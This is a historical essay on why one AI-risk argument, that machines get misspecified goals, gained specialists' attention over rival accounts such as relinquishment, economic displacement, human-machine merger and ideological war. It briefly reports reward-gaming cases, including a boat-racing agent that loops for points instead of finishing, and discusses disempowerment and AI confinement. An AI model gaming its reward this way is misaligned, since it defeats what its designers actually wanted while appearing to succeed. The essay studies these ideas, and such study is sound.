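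The programme succeeded in raising money. Federal spending rose from $270 million in 2000 to more than $1 billion a year about five years later, according to *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, an article by Lane and a former White House colleague. Early products included stain-resistant trousers and better cosmetics. A later article in The New Atlantis reported that none of the money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the basic experiments that the National Research Council called for in 2006.

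Pethokoukis thinks Joy's essay "may have played a role" in this. If so, Joy partly got what he wanted, and his essay came to look alarmist because it had worked. But the programme took shape too early for Joy to have influenced its design. Scientists drew up the research agenda in January 1999, Roco presented the plan to the White House that March, and Clinton announced it on 21 January 2000, before *Wired* published Joy's essay in its April issue. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Christopher Bond mentioned the "hysteria and fear" over genetically modified food, but he and his colleagues mainly worried about how the agencies would manage the money. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy affected the debate in Congress that summer, and Lane remembered very little opposition.

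A more plausible version of the claim is that Drexler's ideas, which raised the prospect of both wonders and a dissolved biosphere, embarrassed anyone asking for public money after Joy's essay. The Foresight Nanotech Institute says Smalley feared that the essay threatened government funding. In his 2004 paper on nanotechnology funding, Drexler blames a coalition of researchers who feared that public concern about the dangers would get in their way. Both accounts come from Drexler's side, but Smalley gave them some support when he ended their 2003 exchange by complaining that Drexler had "scared our children".

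The clearest evidence is the nanotechnology law that Congress passed that year, which left out a study of molecular manufacturing that an earlier draft had included. The New Atlantis reported in 2004 that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. The group's president called Drexler's supporters "denizens of their mom's basements". This shows that the industry wanted nothing to do with Drexler, but not that Joy's essay was the reason. Scientists had been mocking Drexler for a decade before the essay appeared. It probably hardened their rejection, but the only evidence for a stronger claim is the timing.

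### A problem that researchers could work on

Another explanation is that the misspecification argument gave researchers problems to work on. If so, we would expect them to have written most about questions on which one person with a computer could make progress, and the reading list supports this. Its later titles include *Learning What to Value*, *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* and a paper on how to confine an AI.

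Hibbard's work shows how such a problem can advance. In 2001 he proposed motivating machines by human happiness, and Yudkowsky raised his objection about tiny smiling faces. In 2012 Hibbard published a paper on a different design, in which goals refer to a machine's model of the world and are harder to satisfy by fooling its sensors. That year he also wrote a note called *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. Terrans and Cosmists could not have made that sort of progress, because they disagreed about values.

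Sotala and Yampolskiy gave a reason to work on goals before law or economics:

1. Laws, taxes and property rights protect people from machines only if somebody enforces them.
2. People would eventually be too weak to do this themselves, so machines would have to.
3. Those machines would need reliably good values.
4. Any plan like Moravec's therefore needs safe machines first.
5. A safe design might also work if machines became powerful very suddenly, when there would be no time for laws and taxes.

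Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that researchers should concentrate on designing safe machines. Their argument is a good reason to put that problem first, but it does not solve Moravec's problem, because safe machines could enforce whatever property law existed, including one under which pensioners cannot afford food. They also pointed out that making only some AGIs safe is not enough, which they said people often forget.

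The older accounts left work for people outside philosophy and computer science. Joy's plan needed diplomats and inspectors, and Moravec's needed economists. Hanson had published an economic analysis of machine intelligence by 2008, but few other economists studied full automation until language models made it seem close. Most of the people who took up AI risk early were philosophers and computer scientists, and they chose a problem that suited their training.

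Self-interest may also have played a part. Joy asked researchers to stop, while the misspecification argument let them continue if they were careful, which any company would find easier to support. This is a guess based on incentives, and it doesn't fit Yudkowsky well, since he made the misspecification argument but came to want a ban on large training runs.

### What the four did next

Joy left Sun in 2003 after 21 years. *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, a Wired interview from that December, describes him at home in Aspen, Colorado, still worrying about a technological apocalypse. In 2005 he became a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which announced a $200 million fund the next year for companies that defend against pandemics and biological attack. Joy had earlier argued that shields would come too late or be dangerous themselves.

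Moravec co-founded Seegrid, a company near Pittsburgh that makes self-driving warehouse vehicles. Kurzweil joined Google in December 2012 to work on language-processing software.

De Garis went to Xiamen in China, where he planned to build the country's first artificial brain between 2008 and 2011. It would consist of tens of thousands of small neural networks, each evolved on a computer in seconds (de Garis, Goertzel and Xiaoxi, 2010, *The China Brain Project*). He retired in 2010. He now makes free video courses in mathematics and theoretical physics, according to *Professor Dr. Hugo de Garis (virtual guest)*, a biography for the Romanian event Atlantykron. After retiring he also published antisemitic conspiracy writing, which is reason enough for many people not to invite or cite him. But that writing does not explain why, between 2005 and 2010, while he was still a professor, so few specialists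 took up his prediction of war.

Persistence can keep an argument in front of the public without leading specialists to work on it. Kurzweil never stopped defending merger and was publishing books on it as late as 2024, yet it drew far less research than misspecification did. Joy's is the best example of an argument that may have faded because its author stopped defending it. He made his case in a single famous essay and did not follow it with a book, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom spent more than a decade answering objections before *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014.

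### Institutes and funders

Yudkowsky had the support of the Singularity Institute from 2000. It published eight of the 82 works on the reading list. Six of those appeared between 2009 and 2011, a quarter of the list's works from those years. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, opened in 2005. No institute existed to develop Joy's proposal of relinquishment or to study the war de Garis predicted.

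Kurzweil had once been closer to this group, and helped to organise the Singularity Institute's first Singularity Summit, a conference, in 2006. In 2012 his Singularity University bought the Summit and the institute's brand. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and his colleagues continued their research.

In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In April 2014 Stephen Hawking, two other physicists and the AI researcher Stuart Russell warned in an article that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake. Bostrom's book came out that summer, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Miles Brundage noted in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* that Bostrom also saw his ideas gaining ground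 at large technology companies. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on safe AI, and in 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start a centre at Berkeley led by Russell.

This money made the misspecification argument much better known and paid for researchers to work on it, but nearly all of it arrived after the specialists had changed their minds, so it cannot explain why they preferred that argument in 2012. The tiny Singularity Institute is a better candidate, but an institute is not enough by itself. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded in 1986, could not save the study of molecular manufacturing. Singularity University had Google's support but never became a centre for research on whether merger would be safe.

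### Examples from machine learning

In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies began to invest heavily in training such systems. Training made the danger of a wrong goal easy to show. In June 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a research programme on failures caused by wrong goals. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster. Later that year OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The boat found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It went round in circles, crashed and caught fire, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

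This explains well why the argument spread from a small circle to ordinary machine-learning researchers, who could now reproduce the problem on their own computers. It does not explain the circle's own choice, which came earlier. The examples were also not entirely new. In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and rewarded them for speed, and some grew tall and fell over. De Garis was evolving circuits by the same method in those years, but he worried that machines would later change their goals, not that he would get what he had rewarded instead of what he wanted.

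Machine learning also gave the older accounts new evidence. Better language models threaten jobs, make dangerous knowledge easier to find and intensify the rivalry between the United States and China. But researchers cannot run a quick experiment that reproduces an economy without workers or a war between great powers, so those dangers did not attract them in the same way.

### Old ideas under new names

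Some of these accounts seem to have lost more influence than they did, because later writers repeated their ideas without citing them. Sotala and Yampolskiy began their case for worrying about AGI with a gradual story in which AGIs do most jobs better than people, people come to rely on them, and eventually nobody can easily replace the AGIs. Moravec had predicted machines that outdo people at every job, and Joy had quoted Kaczynski on people's dependence on machines. For the claim about jobs, Sotala and Yampolskiy cited Hanson, Miller, the engineer John Storrs Hall and the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick, but not Moravec or Joy.

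Horses had also replaced marsupials as the example for Moravec's argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy took the example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because engines had pushed the value of a horse's work below the cost of its feed. The horses illustrate the same squeeze Moravec described, and the history is sound. The 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment applied the same worry to companies and governments that no longer need people.

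Joy's remedy, relinquishment, has returned with a different justification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would cap training runs, proposes something similar but argues mainly from the risk of misaligned AI. The plan to deter rivals by sabotaging their data centres resembles the Terrans' reasoning, but the rivals are states rather than ideological camps.

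Torres would say that these accounts lost little influence. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres argued in 2024 that transhumanism, the Extropians, the Singularity movement and today's concern with AI risk belong to a single bundle of ideas, and that the hope for a post-human future still drives the race to build AGI. Torres once belonged to these circles and is now one of their fiercest critics. There were personal links between them. Yudkowsky was a regular on the Extropians' mailing list, and Ben Goertzel, who wrote with de Garis about the Chinese brain project, also wrote several of the works on the 2012 reading list. But people in these circles disagreed about the danger. De Garis thought that building superintelligent machines might be worth human extinction, while Yudkowsky has spent most of his career trying to prevent that extinction.

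Resemblance does not prove inheritance either, since someone who thinks about machines that can do every job may arrive at Moravec's squeeze without having read him. A few links are documented, such as Yudkowsky's arguments about *Robot* on a mailing list in 1999. For the newer work on economics and deterrence, the evidence for inheritance is mostly similarity and dates, and only the writers' notes and recollections could show whether they borrowed these ideas or reached them independently.
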